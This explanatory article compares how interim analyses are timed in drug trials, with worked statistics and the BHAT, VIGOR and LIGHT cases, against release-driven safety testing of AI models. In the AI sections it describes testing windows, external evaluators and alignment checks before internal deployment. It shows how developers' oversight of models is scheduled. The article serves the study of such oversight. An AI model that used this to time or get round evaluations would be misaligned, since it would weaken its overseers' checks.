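# Who sets the timing of safety reviews: interim analyses in clinical trials and pre-launch testing of AI models

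## How review dates are set in drug trials and in AI releases

Many large trials of new drugs have an independent committee that looks at the results while the trial is running, so that patients do not keep taking a harmful drug or go without one that clearly works. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also review new models for safety before releasing them, using both their own staff and outside testers. The timing of these reviews is usually decided very differently in the two fields.

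A drug trial committee might review the results once 150 patients have died. Statisticians call this an interim analysis, meaning an analysis of trial results before the trial has ended. An event-driven schedule is based on the number of outcomes, such as deaths or infections, instead of the number of days. If patients die more slowly than the planners expected, the analysis happens later. An AI developer more often starts from a planned launch date, and the tests have to finish before it. If the model arrives late and the launch date doesn't move, the testers have that much less time. A release-driven review is a safety review whose start, length or end depends on a launch date.

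Drug trial committees rarely choose their own timetable for reviews. They usually follow a rule that they and the trial's organisers agreed before anyone had seen results, but they can call extra meetings when something worries them.

### What a monitoring committee sees

The sponsor of a clinical trial is the organization that starts it and is responsible for it, often a drug company, though it can be a university or a government agency. A data monitoring committee is a group of independent experts who review the trial's accumulating results and advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop it. The standard American account of their work is *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), a guidance document from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States.

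A committee may have as few as three members, and most include doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. The FDA advises against appointing doctors who are enrolling patients in the same trial, because knowing about an early trend might change how they recruit. The sponsor generally picks the members, assigns their task and pays them, so the FDA treats independence as a matter of degree.

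Until the trial ends, generally only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports see unblinded data, that is, results that show which treatment each group received. To show why somebody has to see them, the FDA gives the example of a trial of a new diabetes drug in which some patients have heart attacks. Diabetics have more heart attacks than other people anyway, so nobody can tell whether the drug caused a particular one. The only way to detect a problem is to compare the number of heart attacks in the two groups.

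The sponsor sees less of the data than the committee does. Many committee meetings have an open session, where the sponsor's staff can hear about recruitment, dropouts and late data for all treatment groups combined, and a closed session for the comparison between groups. Trials can last for years and may need changes, for instance to the outcome they measure. If the sponsor already knew which group was doing better, such a change would raise suspicion of bias. The FDA even worries that someone who has seen the data might reveal something by facial expression. Blinding also prevents the sponsor from timing a review for when the comparison looks best.

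The committee has privileged access, but it only advises. The sponsor decides whether to stop the trial and is legally responsible for it, including for reporting serious unexpected side effects to the regulator. The FDA adds that it will rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor which decision to make. The international standard for good clinical practice divides the roles the same way. Its definition gives the committee the job of recommending, and is reproduced in *Independent Data Monitoring Committee (IDMC)*, a page from ACRP, a professional association for clinical researchers.

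Some trials have rules that discourage ignoring the advisory committee's advice. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* is the protocol (the written plan) for a trial of chemotherapy and surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lining of the abdomen. The advisory committee reviews safety after 80, 160 and 240 patients have completed treatment. A steering committee, which runs the trial, makes the final decision each time, but it must notify the ethics committee whenever it does not follow the advice.

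### How the timetable gets written

The 2006 guidance is still in force. The FDA's 2024 draft, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, will replace it once final. In July 2026 the FDA still listed the draft as not in effect, and its list of new drug guidances from 12 January to 20 October 2026 includes no final version. Both documents are advice to sponsors. American regulations require a monitoring committee only in emergency research that enrols patients without the usual informed consent, but the FDA recommends one for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness.

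According to the FDA in 2006, a trial's protocol will generally contain either the schedule of interim analyses or the considerations that will determine it, such as an analysis after a certain number of primary outcomes (the main events the trial is designed to measure). How often the monitoring committee meets depends on how quickly the planners expect patients to join and events to occur, and on how risky the treatments seem. Some trials need only one meeting a year, and a very short trial may leave the committee no time to act. The sponsor or steering committee usually also proposes the statistical method for the interim analyses, and the monitoring committee reviews it before it becomes final.

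The charter contains the committee's written rules, including when it meets and what it sees. Either the sponsor or the committee can draft it and ask the other to agree. The FDA sees many advantages in holding the first meeting before the trial begins, so that members can review the protocol, suggest changes and settle the schedule of meetings. The committee therefore has a say in the timetable before there are any results to look at.

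In 2006 the FDA observed that committees typically have a charter, and in its 2024 draft it recommends one for every committee. The charter should cover how often the committee plans to meet, the schedule and basis of the planned analyses, and the conditions for calling an ad hoc meeting. All members should agree to it before any interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols.

Settling the schedule before anyone analyses unblinded data helps prevent bias. Otherwise, someone who had seen that a drug was doing well could time the next analysis to favour it. Each additional analysis also gives an ineffective drug another chance to appear effective, so the planners have to decide beforehand how to limit the number of analyses.

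For that they need a measure of how far along the trial is. The information fraction is the share of the trial's planned total information that investigators have collected so far. Where the information is a count of events, it is a simple ratio:

information fraction = events so far ÷ events planned for the final analysis

A trial that is due to end after 300 deaths reaches an information fraction of 0.5 at the 150th death, whether that takes one year or three. A spending function sets in advance how much of the permitted false-positive risk the trial may use up by each point. For example, *Effect of high-dose intravenous vitamin C on organ support-free days*, the protocol of a trial in severe acute pancreatitis, schedules one interim analysis when about half the participants have completed the assessment of the main outcome, and divides the permitted risk between that analysis and the final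 one.

Even an event-driven interim analysis needs a calendar date, because hospitals keep reporting events while the statisticians work. The analysis excludes new events after this date, which is called the data cut-off.

Protocols often schedule some reviews by date and others by the number of events. In *CompARE*, the protocol of a throat cancer trial, the committee meets six months after recruitment begins and then once a year during recruitment to review side effects and other safety data. The statisticians run the interim analyses only when the required number of events has occurred among patients on the control treatment. A committee can therefore meet on schedule before the main comparison is due.

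### Three powers over timing

Control over timing involves at least three powers: choosing the schedule, calling an extra review, and refusing to finish early. In a drug trial, no single group holds all three.

The schedule is mainly the sponsor's choice, with the committee's agreement, but there are exceptions. In *A pragmatic, multicentre, randomised controlled trial comparing stapled haemorrhoidopexy*, which compares two operations for haemorrhoids, the committee's chair and its other independent members decide how often to hold interim analyses. The planners expected perhaps two before the final analysis. In *Male synthetic sling versus artificial urinary sphincter trial*, the protocol of a trial for men with incontinence after prostate surgery, the chair decides. The haemorrhoid trial's sponsors, a Scottish health board and a university, had no new drug to bring to market, which may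 have made an open timetable easier to accept.

The committee usually decides whether to hold an extra review. The FDA names two occasions for one: a possible safety problem emerging in the trial, and important outside news, such as the results of a related study. If the matter is urgent, the members can meet by telephone. In *CompARE*, the committee may ask at its own discretion to meet more often, and a safety issue can lead to an emergency meeting. *Antidepressants for the prevention of depression following first-episode psychosis (ADEPP)*, a psychiatric trial's protocol, has almost the same wording, which suggests that the arrangement is fairly routine.

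Others can also prompt an extra review. A sponsor can bring outside findings to the committee, and the FDA can ask the sponsor to arrange a meeting between the committee and the agency. This gives the committee a chance to look at safety again. An unplanned test of whether the drug works, however, adds to the false-positive risk that the original schedule was meant to limit.

A monitoring committee's power to refuse to end a trial early is limited in practice. Monitoring plans usually contain stopping boundaries, which set how large the benefit must be at each interim analysis to justify ending the trial early. When results cross a boundary, the committee will normally recommend stopping, but it doesn't have to. The drug may clearly work while a worrying side effect is still unresolved, and the FDA expects sponsors to tell committees to use their own judgement in such a case.

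The committee can withhold its recommendation, but it cannot compel the sponsor to continue the trial. Its refusal has some force because a regulator must approve the drug. If the sponsor stops the trial for benefit before the results have crossed a stopping boundary, it would have to seek approval with findings that are no longer protected against a false positive and may be hard to interpret.

### The steps of an AI release review

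Developers save versions of an AI model, called checkpoints, during training. A release review usually begins when the developer gives a checkpoint to its own testers. Outside organisations may also test it, at the same time or afterwards. Managers then decide whether to launch the model and with which safeguards. If they launch it, the developer publishes a report on the tests, often called a system card.

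Anthropic described this kind of preparation for its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product management, listed internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and adversarial testing by outsiders, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Shortly before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that the model would be available soon and that details of the tests would follow in the system card at launch. It released Astra on 3 September 2026 and published its *Safety overview* (2026) the same day. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first and paying customers followed within days. Outsiders without early access therefore had only those few days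 to study the results before the model reached a wide public.

Developers often start using a model themselves before they release it, which is called internal deployment. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI set up an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. The evaluation checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The date of a review held before internal use need not change when the launch date does.

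An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model. Its testing window runs from its testers' first access to the date their findings are due. One external evaluator, METR, studies what AI models can do on their own. In June 2026 it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and access to the model's raw reasoning for the evaluation. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

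A fixed launch date can reduce the time for almost any of these steps. If training overruns, testing starts late. The developer can save time by giving testers an earlier checkpoint, but then they are testing a somewhat different model from the one the public will use. Outside testers are especially likely to run short of time, because they can't start until they get access and they need time to learn how to run the model. If a fault turns up near the end, managers must decide whether to launch with it, add a safeguard around the model, or retrain and test again, which takes longest. If the report must appear on launch day, writing it also leaves less time for testing.

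Developers can partly compensate for remaining doubt with broad safeguards. Fable 5 launched with a system that sent certain risky requests to a weaker model. Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately more conservative at launch, even though this meant diverting some legitimate scientific and security work.

In this arrangement, the developer usually decides when the testing window opens, when it closes, and whether to allow another round of tests before release. Testers can decline to endorse the result, or can publish that they ran short of time if their agreement allows it, but the developer can still launch the model.

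The main difference between METR and a trial's monitoring committee is that the committee has the advantage of a charter, which sets what it can access and when it meets before there are any results to dispute. They also differ in payment, since sponsors pay committee members and METR accepts no payment for its evaluations.

Outside testing of AI models has closely followed launches, as the dates of METR's reports show. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the report on GPT-4.5 under 27 February 2025 and the one on GPT-5 under 7 August 2025, the days OpenAI released those models. METR has also tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement. It could choose when to do that work only because the models were already public.

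An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator with continuing access to a developer's models, similar to an employee's. Such an evaluator has a better chance of working before release without a launch deadline. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew partly on an embedded exercise. It assessed whole companies instead of single models, and METR designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals, independent of public releases.

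## The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial and the statistics of moving a look

Safety reviews held on a regular schedule, independent of a launch date, can still have timing problems. The committee that monitored the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial met about every six months, but its statistical rule assumed that the same number of deaths would occur between one meeting and the next. The mismatch did no obvious harm to the trial, which ended early, in 1981, with a clear result. But it led two statisticians, Gordon Lan and David DeMets, to develop a method that lets a committee change the timing of an interim analysis (also called a look) without raising the risk of a false positive.

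### Six meetings in two and a half years

In the 1970s doctors suspected that beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, might help patients after a recent heart attack. Several long-term trials had been inconclusive, some because they were too small, so the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American government agency, sponsored a larger one. Between June 1978 and October 1980 its investigators randomly assigned 3,837 patients to the beta-blocker propranolol or a placebo, starting 5 to 21 days after the heart attack. The main outcome was death from any cause, and the investigators planned to follow patients until June 1982.

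The committee planned seven looks, the last at the scheduled end of the trial. At each look, the statisticians calculated a test statistic, which is the difference in deaths between the two groups divided by its standard error. If a drug does nothing, a single test gives a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 5% of the time. The deaths and test statistics below come from *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* (1996), a software manual that uses the trial as an example. The stopping boundaries follow from the tables in Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006), *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*.

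| Look | Deaths so far | Test statistic | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1979 | 56 | 1.68 | 5.46 |
| October 1979 | 77 | 2.24 | 3.86 |
| March 1980 | 126 | 2.37 | 3.15 |
| October 1980 | 177 | 2.30 | 2.73 |
| April 1981 | 247 | 2.34 | 2.44 |
| October 1981 | 318 | 2.82 | 2.23 |

The April 1981 meeting was difficult because a Norwegian trial of a similar drug, timolol, had just reported that deaths fell from 16.2% to 10.4%, and propranolol was just short of its own boundary. In *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial*, Friedman, DeMets and Hardy explain why the committee continued the trial. Other beta-blocker trials had given conflicting results, and nobody knew the long-term effects. Every patient was at least six months past the heart attack, and there was no evidence that starting a beta-blocker that late helped, so the members saw no ethical problem in leaving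 the placebo group untreated. The committee did advise NHLBI to tell the investigators about the timolol results.

By October the statistic was well past the boundary, but the committee still argued about whether to stop the trial. One reason to continue was that patients would probably take the drug for years, and very few had completed four years in the trial. Doctors might also find a shortened trial less convincing. But the statisticians calculated that nine more months were very unlikely to change the conclusion, even if propranolol gave no further benefit in that time. The investigators had also promised patients in the consent form that the trial would stop as soon as they knew that the drug helped. The committee voted narrowly to recommend stopping, and NHLBI accepted.

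The trial ended nine months early. Over an average of about two years, 7.2% of the propranolol group and 9.8% of the placebo group died, according to NHLBI's *The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (BHAT)*, so the death rate was roughly a quarter lower with propranolol. Serious side effects were uncommon, and the investigators recommended the drug for at least three years after a heart attack in patients who could safely take it.

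### Why repeated looks raise the risk of a false positive

In October 1979, after 77 deaths, the test statistic was above 1.96, so a committee using the ordinary 5% test would have stopped the trial. It would have been right about propranolol, but a committee that applies this test at every look will declare useless drugs effective far more than 5% of the time.

If a drug does nothing, its test statistic still drifts up and down by chance as deaths accumulate. Each test is another chance to find the statistic beyond 1.96, so a trial that tests repeatedly and stops at the first such value is more likely to produce a false positive than one that tests only at the end. Proschan and colleagues calculate a false-positive risk of 8.3% for two equally spaced looks, 14.2% for five and 19.3% for ten. The risk approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit, but very slowly, reaching only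 about 53% after 1,000 looks.

Five independent experiments would give a risk of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 22.6%. The figure for five looks at one trial is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. The spacing also matters, because a very early look shares little data with the later ones. A schedule with some extremely early looks can push the risk close to 22.6%.

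The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that the risks add up to 5% over the whole trial. By the late 1970s statisticians had more than one way to do this.

In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same raised threshold at every look. With five looks and an overall false-positive risk of 5%, the test statistic must exceed 2.41 instead of 1.96. This allows a trial to stop early when a drug works very well, but a drug that finishes the trial at 2.2 fails, although it would have passed if nobody had looked at the results along the way. To keep a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial with five looks needs about 21% more patients than a trial with none. Pocock later cautioned against using the procedure. The propranolol trial would have stopped on the same date under Pocock's procedure, because the threshold for seven looks is 2.49 and the trial's statistic first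 exceeded that in October 1981.

In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls as a constant divided by √t, where t is the information fraction. For seven looks the constant is 2.063, which gives 5.46 at the first look and 2.06 at the last. This makes stopping early very hard but keeps the final test close to an ordinary one, and a trial with five looks needs only about 3% more patients than one with a single analysis. The propranolol committee adopted the boundary from a copy of the paper before it was published. Friedman and colleagues report that the members liked how hard it made stopping early on, when there are few deaths and the first patients may not be typical. They also thought a final threshold near 1.96 would make the result easier to explain to doctors.

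Both methods assume the planners know the number of looks in advance and each look adds the same amount of information. In the propranolol trial, the six looks added 56, 21, 49, 51, 70 and 71 deaths. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, recall that some statisticians later criticized the trial for these unequal steps. Simulations by DeMets and Mitchell Gail then showed that unequal steps usually make little difference with the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, so there was no strong reason to doubt the result.

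The plan had no boundary for an extra meeting if the committee had wanted one, perhaps between the fifth and sixth looks, or a month after the sixth to settle a remaining question. This was a practical worry. Lan, Rosenberger and Lachin (1993) note in *Use of spending functions for occasional or continuous monitoring of data* that trials progress unpredictably and their schedules of looks often have to change.

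### Fixing the spending function instead of the dates

Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, proposed that planners fix only the spending function in advance and leave open the number and dates of the looks. The function a(t), where t is the information fraction, rises from zero at t = 0 to the full permitted risk at t = 1.

One such function imitates the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. Its derivation assumes that a committee watches the results continuously. If the drug does nothing, the test statistic multiplied by √t behaves like a random walk that is equally likely to go up or down. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is a constant C divided by √t, so multiplying it by √t gives a flat line at height C.

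The planners need the chance that the walk has touched the line by time t. Once a walk has touched the line, it is equally likely to be above or below it at time t. For every walk that is above the line at that moment, there is therefore another that touched it and fell back. The chance of having touched the line is twice the chance of being above it:

a(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(C/√t)] = 2 − 2Φ(C/√t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The constant depends on the permitted risk. For a one-sided test, in which only a benefit counts as a positive result, the usual limit is 2.5%. Setting a(1) = 0.025 gives C = 2.241, so

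a(t) = 2 − 2Φ(2.241/√t)

A real committee looks only now and then. At each look it can use all the risk that has become available since the previous one. If Z₁ is the test statistic at the first look, the boundary b₁ is the number for which, with a useless drug,

P(Z₁ > b₁) = a(t₁)

The second boundary, b₂, covers the trials that did not stop at the first look:

P(Z₁ ≤ b₁ and Z₂ > b₂) = a(t₂) − a(t₁)

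The statisticians continue in this way until the final analysis, when the total reaches 2.5%. Each calculation uses only the current look and the earlier ones, so the committee can add, drop or move a later look without changing the boundaries it has already used.

A hypothetical trial will end after 300 deaths, with one interim look planned for the 150th. At half the information, 2.241/√0.5 is about 3.17, and a(0.5) is about 0.0015. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.96 with that probability, so the boundary is 2.96. If several members are unavailable and the committee cannot meet until 180 patients have died, the trial is at 60% of the information, a(0.6) is about 0.0038, and the boundary falls to about 2.67.

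The later look has a lower boundary because more of the evidence is in. It also uses more of the risk, leaving about 0.0212 for the final analysis instead of 0.0235 and raising the final boundary from about 1.97 to 1.98. The method keeps the total risk of passing a useless drug at 2.5% in both cases, but the date of the look can still decide what happens to a particular trial. A trial with a test statistic of 2.8 would continue after a look at the 150th death but could stop after a look at the 180th.

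Statisticians now do these calculations with standard software. *Spending functions*, a chapter in the manual for the program gsDesign, works through a trial with five planned analyses. The third takes place after 575 patients instead of about 529, the trial skips the fourth, and the last comes slightly early. The program lowers the third boundary from 2.69 to 2.59. It also lowers the final one from 2.03 to 2.01, because the risk set aside for the skipped look is still available.

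The method needs an estimate of the trial's total information, which can be badly wrong. The planners of the propranolol trial expected 628 deaths, but patients died at a lower rate than planned, and a later estimate was about 400. If the total is 628, the October 1981 look came at 51% of the information. The O'Brien–Fleming type of spending function gives a boundary just under 3 at that point, and propranolol's test statistic of 2.82 would have missed it. With a total of 400, the same look came at about 80% of the information, and 2.82 is well above the boundary of about 2.3.

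Planners can avoid relying on the estimate by basing the amount of risk used on the share of the trial's planned duration that has passed. *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* applies this to the propranolol data with a function that uses up the risk at an even rate, which gives a boundary of 2.38 in October 1981. If progress is measured in deaths out of 628 instead, the same function gives 2.54. The propranolol result first crosses the boundary at that look with either measure, which suggests that the choice of function mattered at least as much as the choice of how to measure progress.

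### When the results influence the date

All these calculations assume that nobody chooses the time of a look in response to the interim results. Committee members can postpone a meeting because of a holiday without violating this assumption, but they violate it if they see a statistic just below the boundary and decide to meet again in one month instead of six. The boundary for the new look is correct only for a date picked without regard to the data, and the committee has picked this date because of the data.

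The committee sees the comparison between treatment groups, so it has the best reasons to want another look, but it is also the most likely to break the condition. In drug trials, at least, a properly blinded sponsor can move a look for practical reasons without affecting the false-positive risk. AI tests often have no single running statistic to which this mathematics could apply.

Lan and DeMets measured how much harm a breach does in a 1989 study, *Changing frequency of interim analyses in sequential monitoring*. They started with looks planned at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the information. Whenever the test statistic came within 20% of the boundary without crossing it, they doubled the number of remaining looks. They tried this with both Pocock-type and O'Brien–Fleming-type spending functions. According to Proschan and colleagues, it hardly changed the false-positive risk or the chance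 of detecting a real effect.

In a 1992 study, *Effects of assumption violations on type I error rate in group sequential monitoring*, Michael Proschan, Dean Follmann and Myron Waclawiw deliberately tried to raise the false-positive risk by timing looks according to the results so far. For trials with three looks, they fixed the first and last and searched for the time of the middle one that would give those results the best chance of reaching significance. For trials with more looks, they used a simpler search that still went further than any realistic committee would. Neither search raised the risk by more than about a tenth, for instance from 2.5% to 2.75%.

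DeMets and Lan describe the 1992 study a little differently. They say that deliberately abusing a spending function can double the risk in the worst case, but that with the commonly used functions even calculated attempts raise it no more than could reasonably happen by accident. The two accounts are probably compatible. DeMets and Lan say their own reassuring result holds for smooth functions that do not rise sharply just after a look, and the doubling presumably needs a function that does, which planners can avoid choosing.

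A committee also gains very little by looking again almost immediately. In one example from Proschan and colleagues, the third look, at 60% of the information, has a boundary of 2.68. If the committee looks again at 61%, it has hardly any new data and the boundary is nearly the same, at 2.73.

These effects are small, which weakens the statistical case against letting a committee add a look when it is worried, provided it keeps to a spending function chosen in advance.

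### Why harm needs less proof

The boundaries described so far protect against wrongly concluding that a drug works. Committees also look for harm, and the FDA states in its 2024 draft that it is usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial early for harm than for benefit. Repeated looks can produce false alarms about harm just as they produce false claims of benefit, so a lower standard means that some trials of harmless drugs will be stopped.

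The main argument for accepting this is that the two mistakes have different consequences. If a committee wrongly concludes that a drug works, doctors may give it to patients for years. If it wrongly concludes that a drug is harmful, future patients may lose a useful treatment, which is also serious. But to make the second mistake less likely, the committee would have to keep participants on a drug that appears to be hurting them until more had been hurt. Lan and DeMets made a related argument in 1983, that because nobody wants to prove a new treatment harmful, the boundary for harm in a trial against placebo need not mirror the boundary for benefit.

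The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. It stopped early, with less than 10% of the expected events, because some of the drugs unexpectedly proved harmful. DeMets and Lan credit the trial's spending function with allowing the committee to review the data at unscheduled times. A strict O'Brien–Fleming boundary is extremely high that early in a trial, but CAST's planners had chosen a function that was less conservative at the start.

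One of the drugs went on to a second trial, CAST II. Because the other two had done harm, the investigators wanted it to be easier to conclude that this one was harmful too. They used two separate spending functions, one allowing a 5% risk of wrongly finding harm and the other a 2.5% risk of wrongly finding benefit. The total exceeds the traditional 5%, but the investigators saw no sense in adding two such different errors.

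A committee sometimes has reason to wait for firmer evidence of harm. The FDA gives the example of a drug that seems to improve the main outcome but also seems to raise the risk of an important side effect. Patients and doctors then need a fairly precise estimate of that risk to decide whether the benefit is worth it. Proschan and colleagues add the example of a treatment already in widespread use. Ending the trial at the first bad sign would protect the people in it, but doctors elsewhere might keep prescribing the treatment unless the evidence was strong enough to change their minds.

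## VIGOR, LIGHT and aducanumab: trials in which the date of an analysis changed the answer

A spending function limits the risk of a false positive however often a committee looks at the results. It does not prevent a sponsor from ending its count of harms before its count of benefits, or people from treating an early result as final once it becomes public. The first problem occurred in a trial of the arthritis drug rofecoxib, and the second in a trial of the obesity drug naltrexone–bupropion. Both drugs reached the market. In two later trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, the analysis took place when the protocol required it but still gave a misleading forecast.

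### VIGOR: an earlier cut-off for heart attacks

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx. Its VIGOR trial (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research) compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, mainly to find out which did less damage to the stomach and gut. The trial had 8,076 patients, all with rheumatoid arthritis, according to BTW Media. Rofecoxib did less damage, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000.

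The investigators also recorded heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. Merck stopped counting these on 10 February 2000, about a month before it stopped counting gastrointestinal events. Three patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks after 10 February, and the article left them out. Three of the journal's editors later published the figures with and without these three heart attacks in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005).

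| Patients | Heart attacks counted | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Up to the cut-off | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39–17.37) |
| All | With the later three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68–20.13) |
| No need for aspirin | Up to the cut-off | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63–10.02) |
| No need for aspirin | With the later three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91–12.78) |

A relative risk of 4.25 means heart attacks were 4.25 times as common on rofecoxib. The 95% interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, so if it includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference between the drugs.

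The date made little difference for patients as a whole. The extra weeks added about 383 patient-years to each group. Patients on rofecoxib had 7.8 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years in those weeks, close to the earlier rate of 7.3. The relative risk rose because nobody on naproxen had a heart attack in that time, though fewer than one would have been expected at that group's earlier rate.

The date mattered more for a claim about which patients were at risk. Eight of the first 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib were in patients whose medical history called for aspirin, although these patients contributed only about 4% of the patient time. The article concluded that their risk differed from everyone else's, which would have reassured doctors treating patients with no history of heart trouble. All three missing heart attacks were in the other patients. The confidence interval for that group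 still just includes 1 when those three are counted, so the full count weakens the reassurance but does not prove harm.

The editors also objected that the article presented the difference as a reduction in risk with naproxen, when it could equally be an increase with rofecoxib. Researchers can't tell these apart in a trial with no placebo group.

Merck's defence was that it had fixed the cut-off in advance. Claire Bombardier, the Toronto rheumatologist who led the trial, told the Canadian medical journal CMAJ (2006) that the monitoring committee noticed a trend in cardiovascular events a few weeks before the trial closed. It did not tell the trial's steering committee, she said, because it wasn't recommending a stop and did not want to unblind anyone. Merck wanted to follow the monitoring committee's recommendations, and chose an earlier cut-off so that experts would have time to confirm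 each cardiovascular event and the trial could still meet its deadlines. The academic investigators later reviewed the trial and were satisfied that Merck had made this decision before the three heart attacks occurred.

If so, Merck did not choose the date in order to exclude those three patients. But Bombardier's account suggests that the company chose it near the end of the trial, so "in advance" probably meant before their heart attacks, not before the trial began. An earlier cut-off for harm does not by itself bias the relative risk. But it leaves fewer events to analyse, which widens the confidence interval, while the analysis of benefit includes every event.

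In March 2006 the editors reaffirmed their concern and, as CMAJ reports, called the earlier cut-off an "untenable feature of trial design". They thought the authors should have told them about the two dates. Bombardier replied that journals did not normally report cut-off dates then. She and her academic colleagues refused to issue a correction, arguing that three more heart attacks would not have changed the risk appreciably.

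They had a point about the overall relative risk, but it doesn't explain why the article never mentioned the three patients. According to Curfman and colleagues, a memorandum of 5 July 2000 shows that at least two authors knew about them four and a half months before publication, and at least two weeks before submitting the first of two revisions. The editors also found that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission. A footnote with both dates and the later cases would have let readers judge.

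Merck (2006) also said in its defense that it had promptly disclosed the later events to the FDA. According to a timeline in CMAJ, it did so on 2 August 2000, more than three months before the article appeared. The FDA posted a review with all 20 heart attacks in February 2001. The regulator therefore had the complete count, which the journal's readers lacked. Berman (2021), who studied internal Merck e-mails, argues that the company knew of the increased risk while it was promoting the drug.

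A later trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo in people at risk of bowel polyps, so naproxen could not affect the result. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* reports that 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, a relative risk of 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11). Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004.

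### LIGHT: an early look built in for approval

The FDA itself asked for an early analysis of LIGHT, a trial of the obesity drug naltrexone–bupropion (Contrave). Two earlier obesity drugs, fenfluramine and sibutramine, had left the market after evidence that they harmed the heart, and Contrave had slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate in its first trials. The FDA therefore refused to approve Contrave until its developer, Orexigen, tested its effect on the heart.

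In the trial reported in *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016), investigators at 266 American centres randomly assigned 8,910 overweight or obese patients at increased risk of heart disease to naltrexone-bupropion or a placebo. They counted each patient's first heart attack, stroke or death from cardiovascular disease, and compared the groups using the hazard ratio, which is the rate of these events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo.

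The FDA mainly wanted to rule out serious harm, and it set one limit for approval and a stricter one for the end of the trial. After about 87 events, roughly a quarter of the planned 378, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio had to be below 2.0 for the FDA to approve the drug while the trial continued. After all 378, it had to be below 1.4. The drug could therefore pass the early analysis with an estimated hazard ratio as high as 1.31, but would need 1.14 or less at the end.

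This arrangement depended on secrecy. Only a small team at Orexigen was supposed to see the early result, so that it could prepare the application. Everyone running the trial was to stay blinded, and the FDA agreed to keep the result confidential until the trial ended.

| Share of planned events | Events on placebo | Events on the drug | Hazard ratio | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59 | 35 | 0.59 | 0.39–0.90 (95%) |
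| 50% | 102 | 90 | 0.88 | 0.57–1.34 (99.7%) |
| 64% | 124 | 119 | 0.95 | 0.65–1.38 (99.7%) |

The monitoring committee gave Orexigen the 25% result in November 2013. The confidence interval was far below 2.0, and the FDA approved Contrave on 10 September 2014. In March 2015, with the trial still running, Orexigen released the result through a patent publication and a filing with the financial regulator. The patent claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk and cited a 41% reduction. The media reported that the drug protected the heart.

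The monitoring committee's 50% analysis, finished on 3 March, showed that most of the apparent benefit had gone. After the first look, a further 84 patients on the drug and 65 on placebo had events.

Even before the patent appeared, the FDA had ruled that LIGHT could no longer be used for the 1.4 test, because far more people inside and outside the company had learned the early result than the application required. The FDA announced this when it approved the drug, but still encouraged Orexigen to finish the trial.

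Doctors and patients learned of the result through the patent. Contrave was already on the market, so participants who read that it prevented heart attacks could leave the trial and ask their own doctor for it. The trial's academic leaders concluded that they could no longer complete the trial properly. On 12 May 2015 they recommended stopping it. Orexigen agreed, as did Takeda, which had taken over as sponsor. The academic leaders also decided to publish results from the 50% analysis, to correct the impression that the drug protected the heart.

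In Orexigen's favour, the 25% interim analysis was enough to rule out a doubling of cardiovascular risk, which was its purpose, and Nissen and colleagues accept that finding. But Orexigen used the result in its patent as evidence of benefit, which the analysis was not designed to test.

Nissen and colleagues reject the conclusion that the drug passed the 1.4 test, although the upper limits were 1.34 at 50% of events and 1.38 at 64%. The protocol reserved the test for the end of the trial, and only 37.5% of the patients in the drug group were still taking it a year after joining. When most people stop taking a drug, the two groups become more alike, and a harmful drug can look safe. Nissen and colleagues called for a new trial, which would take at least three or four years. In a commentary quoted by AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study*, Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty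 described approval on interim safety data as "a carefully drawn compromise, not an entitlement".

### Why early estimates swing

With two groups of equal size, the uncertainty in a hazard ratio depends almost entirely on the number of events, d:

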